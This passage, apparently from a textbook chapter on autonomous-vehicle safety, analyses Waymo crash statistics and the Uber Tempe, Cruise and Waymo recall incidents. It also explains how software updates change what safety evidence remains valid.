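The institute's analysis is independent of Waymo, but it relies on mileage that Waymo supplied and accounts that the operators wrote. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) shows how much the wording of these accounts can matter. Jang used a language model to read them and compared its answers with the separately recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes the contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's answers agreed in only seven.

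Even when Jang used the contact points instead, automated cars were struck from behind about eight times as often as they struck the vehicle ahead. Among human drivers the two are equally common. This is good evidence that automated cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead.

A car that often brakes for nothing should get hit from behind more often. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Waymo's own figures show a smaller reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes (48%) than in most other types. False braking may therefore cause some crashes, but there is no sign that it cancels out the safety benefit.

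Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample had no occupants. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between automated and human driving in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This reply is convincing because empty seats cannot explain a drop in crashes severe enough to deploy airbags.

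Choosing which human drivers to compare a system with is harder. Teoh and colleagues say that outperforming the average driver does not by itself make a system safe. Crash rates for attentive drivers would be a stricter benchmark, but nobody records how many miles people drive while attentive.

Robotaxis also replace professional drivers, who may be safer than average. In July 2026 a research programme at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans reported that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. Nessen (2026) reports in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* that the researchers have since retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. Even with sound data, the result would have been weak because it used only three Waymo crashes, and chance variation in that count alone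 would allow a true ratio from 0.3 to 4.4. Professional drivers are still a sensible benchmark, but good data for the comparison are missing.

### Which severities the data settle

Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes, serious-injury crashes and airbag-deployment crashes than the average human driver on surface streets in the cities studied. Even the smallest reduction within each uncertainty interval is large, and no known bias is big enough to reverse the result.

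It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human-driven cars. Waymo includes fatal crashes in the serious category and says it has driven too few miles to judge them separately. At the human rate of 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about six of its cars would have been in one. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate would be 1.7 if one of its three serious crashes was fatal, which is below the human rate, and 2.3 if two were, which is slightly above it. The comparison is rough because the Waymo and human data do not cover exactly the same areas and years.

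None of these figures applies to other companies or to freeways. They also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Developers can learn more from an incident than from an incident rate if they work out why the safety goal wasn't met. They may have had no requirement for the situation, or the wrong one, or the system may have failed to meet a sound one. If the requirement was wrong, retraining the policy to meet it more reliably would make the problem worse.

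On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 s before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it switched, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would keep crossing. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

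The software recognised the danger 1.2 s before impact, when the car was travelling at about 69 km/h. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking to limit false braking. The car still did not brake fully after the delay, because Uber reserved full braking for collisions that the car could prevent altogether. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and relied instead on the safety driver, who was looking at a phone.

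The car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h. If it had begun full braking half a second after recognising the danger, as in the running example, it would have hit her at about 45 km/h, with half the energy.

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. The software contributed to the crash because its specification didn't cover people crossing outside crosswalks and had the wrong requirements for when to brake. The software suppressed braking as designed, so checking it against its specification would not have revealed the fault.

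Uber removed the delay, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and left Volvo's system switched on. When it ran the new software on the recorded sensor data, braking began more than 4 s before the original impact. That shows the changes would have helped in this crash, but developers can easily fit software to one recording. Uber resumed limited testing in December 2018 and sold its self-driving division two years later, so road data never showed how well the changes worked.

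### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 6 m.

Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, but the requirement was wrong because it let the car move before the system had located the person. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that an attentive human would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. The perception error mattered so much only because the fallback relied on an accurate account of the collision.

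Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a collision. It estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver, so a clean record over that distance would have provided almost no evidence about this hazard.

Cruise had little chance to show that the remedy worked, because California suspended its driverless permits that month and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. NHTSA also penalised Cruise for leaving the dragging out of its first reports of the crash. Crash statistics based on operators' reports depend on operators disclosing such details.

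### School buses

In much of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so in Austin and Atlanta. One car passed a bus while a student was still in the road, according to a letter from Austin's school district reported by Michigan Public (2025).

The fault did not always lie in detecting the bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped, or were stopping, and then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. A requirement to "stop for a school bus with flashing lights" would accept that behaviour. The correct version needs the operator "until":

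G (lights flashing → stopped until lights off),

with an allowance for the time the car needs to stop. The recall report also mentions features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, so two rules may have conflicted. If Waymo had already specified the full rule, this was a system failing a sound requirement. If it had specified only the stop, part of the requirement was missing. The public record does not settle which.

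Waymo installed a software fix on all affected cars by 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. The violations continued after the fix, and the NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate, because most of the reported incidents happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says that it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026. Later updates may have worked, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

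For a software recall, "complete" means that every car has the new version. It does not mean that the behaviour has stopped.

### Police signals and closed lanes

Another Waymo recall concerns a similar fault. On 8 May 2026 a police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. As with the buses, the car responded to the signal but moved off too early. The specification probably omitted a requirement that an officer's order stay in force until the officer cancels it, even when the car can no longer see the officer. Waymo finished updating its fleet on 6 November 2026, too recently to judge the result.

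Waymo's cars have also driven into closed freeway construction zones, failing to meet a sound requirement to stay out. The company recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026 and began updating their software on 16 June to recognise and avoid such zones, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes Waymo's filing, which attributes some of the events to a failure to recognise the zone.

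The hazard returned, and AutoSpies lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November. One Waymo car also tried to get around a police roadblock on a freeway. California barred the company's cars from freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the United States. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company then filed a second recall and was still developing a software remedy in late November. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

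Withdrawing a system from freeways narrows its operational design domain. This gives up a lot of useful service, but it works immediately because it does not depend on the network recognising the hazard.

In another recall, the system detected the hazard but responded too weakly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads, a Waymo car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. Training the system to detect floods better would therefore not have been enough.

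### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle and that the car braked from 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before contact. Waymo used its own model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 23 km/h.

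The difference is plausible. With braking at 8 m/s², it corresponds to a human who starts braking about a quarter of a second later than the car did. But the comparison assumes that the human approaches at the same speed as the car. Under the running example's assumptions, a car approaching about 1 km/h slower would have stopped before reaching the child.

NHTSA is investigating whether, at that earlier stage, the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians around, and whether it kept to the speed limit. The NTSB is also investigating. Neither agency has announced a finding on the car's approach speed, so it is too early to classify the case with confidence. By Waymo's account, the car responded well in the emergency. If it approached too fast, either the requirement for driving near schools was missing or too lenient, or the system did not follow a sound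 one.

### What an update does to the evidence

Every remedy described above changes the software, and some may change the learned policy, so an update that fixes a known fault can also weaken the evidence that the system is safe. Which evidence must be gathered again depends on what it relied on.

| Evidence | After the policy is retrained | What to rerun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard list and specifications | Still valid if the operational design domain is the same | Nothing, but add hazards found in operation |
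| Proof about the network or its control loop | No longer applies | The whole proof |
| Perception contract | The proof about the control code still applies | The check that perception errors stay within the contract |
| Conformal error bound | No longer applies | Calibration on drives by the new version |
| Runtime shield | Still valid if the shield, its sensors and the brakes are unchanged | Measurements of task success and intervention rate |
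| Counterfactual pairs and saved failures | The scenes remain useful, but the results do not | Every scene, followed by a new search |
| Track and reference-driver tests | Results describe the old version | The emergency scenarios, including any that prompted the update |
| Miles driven | Evidence about earlier versions and the process that approved them | Monitoring of the new version from its first mile |

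Developers should also keep some test scenes out of training. If they train a controller on every past failure, its success on those scenes shows little about how it will handle new ones.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions and defends this as normal practice in road-safety research. The pooled record supports the claim that Waymo's process for approving releases has worked so far, but it is weaker evidence about any particular release, especially after a large change. Waymo's sixth-generation system had only just entered service in June 2026, so it can have driven only a small share of the 271.3 million miles.

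Recent miles can reveal a large deterioration fairly quickly. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, which implies about 3.9 million a week in the first half of 2026. Suppose a new software version goes to the whole fleet, and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in injury crashes, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a doubling of the rate from 0.67 per million miles would take about 15 million miles, or four weeks. Detecting a 25% rise would take about 160 million miles, or 41 weeks, and the operator would probably have changed the software again by then.

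### Watching for new failures

Operators therefore need to track events more frequent than injury crashes, such as hard braking, near misses, shield interventions, traffic violations and requests for remote help. A rise in any of them after an update is a reason to pause the rollout. Releasing each version to a small part of the fleet first limits the harm a faulty version can do, but it also slows the collection of miles.

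The car's own logs are not enough to find every violation, because a system that wrongly treats passing a school bus as legal will not record it as a violation. The Austin school district documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo vehicles, and School Bus Fleet reports that five came after Waymo had sent the district a letter of reassurance. Police reports, complaints and recordings from other vehicles can reveal errors that the policy and its monitor share.

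Changes in reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting a crash, so a fall in total reports after that date may not mean fewer crashes. Counts of injuries and airbag deployments are more reliable for comparisons over time.

When a new kind of failure appears, the operator can first keep its cars out of the situations where it occurs. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as Austin's school district had requested. The operator can then correct the requirement or the policy, test the system on the recorded incident and many variations of it, and rerun the rest of the safety tests.

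Before the cars return, the operator should also decide how much evidence will count as success. Education Week (2026) reports that Waymo told a local broadcaster its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the number is 3,000, showing a violation rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 encounters without a violation, or ten weeks of term. Someone must check those encounters without relying on the car's own classification of them, and the count starts again if an update changes how the car behaves around buses.
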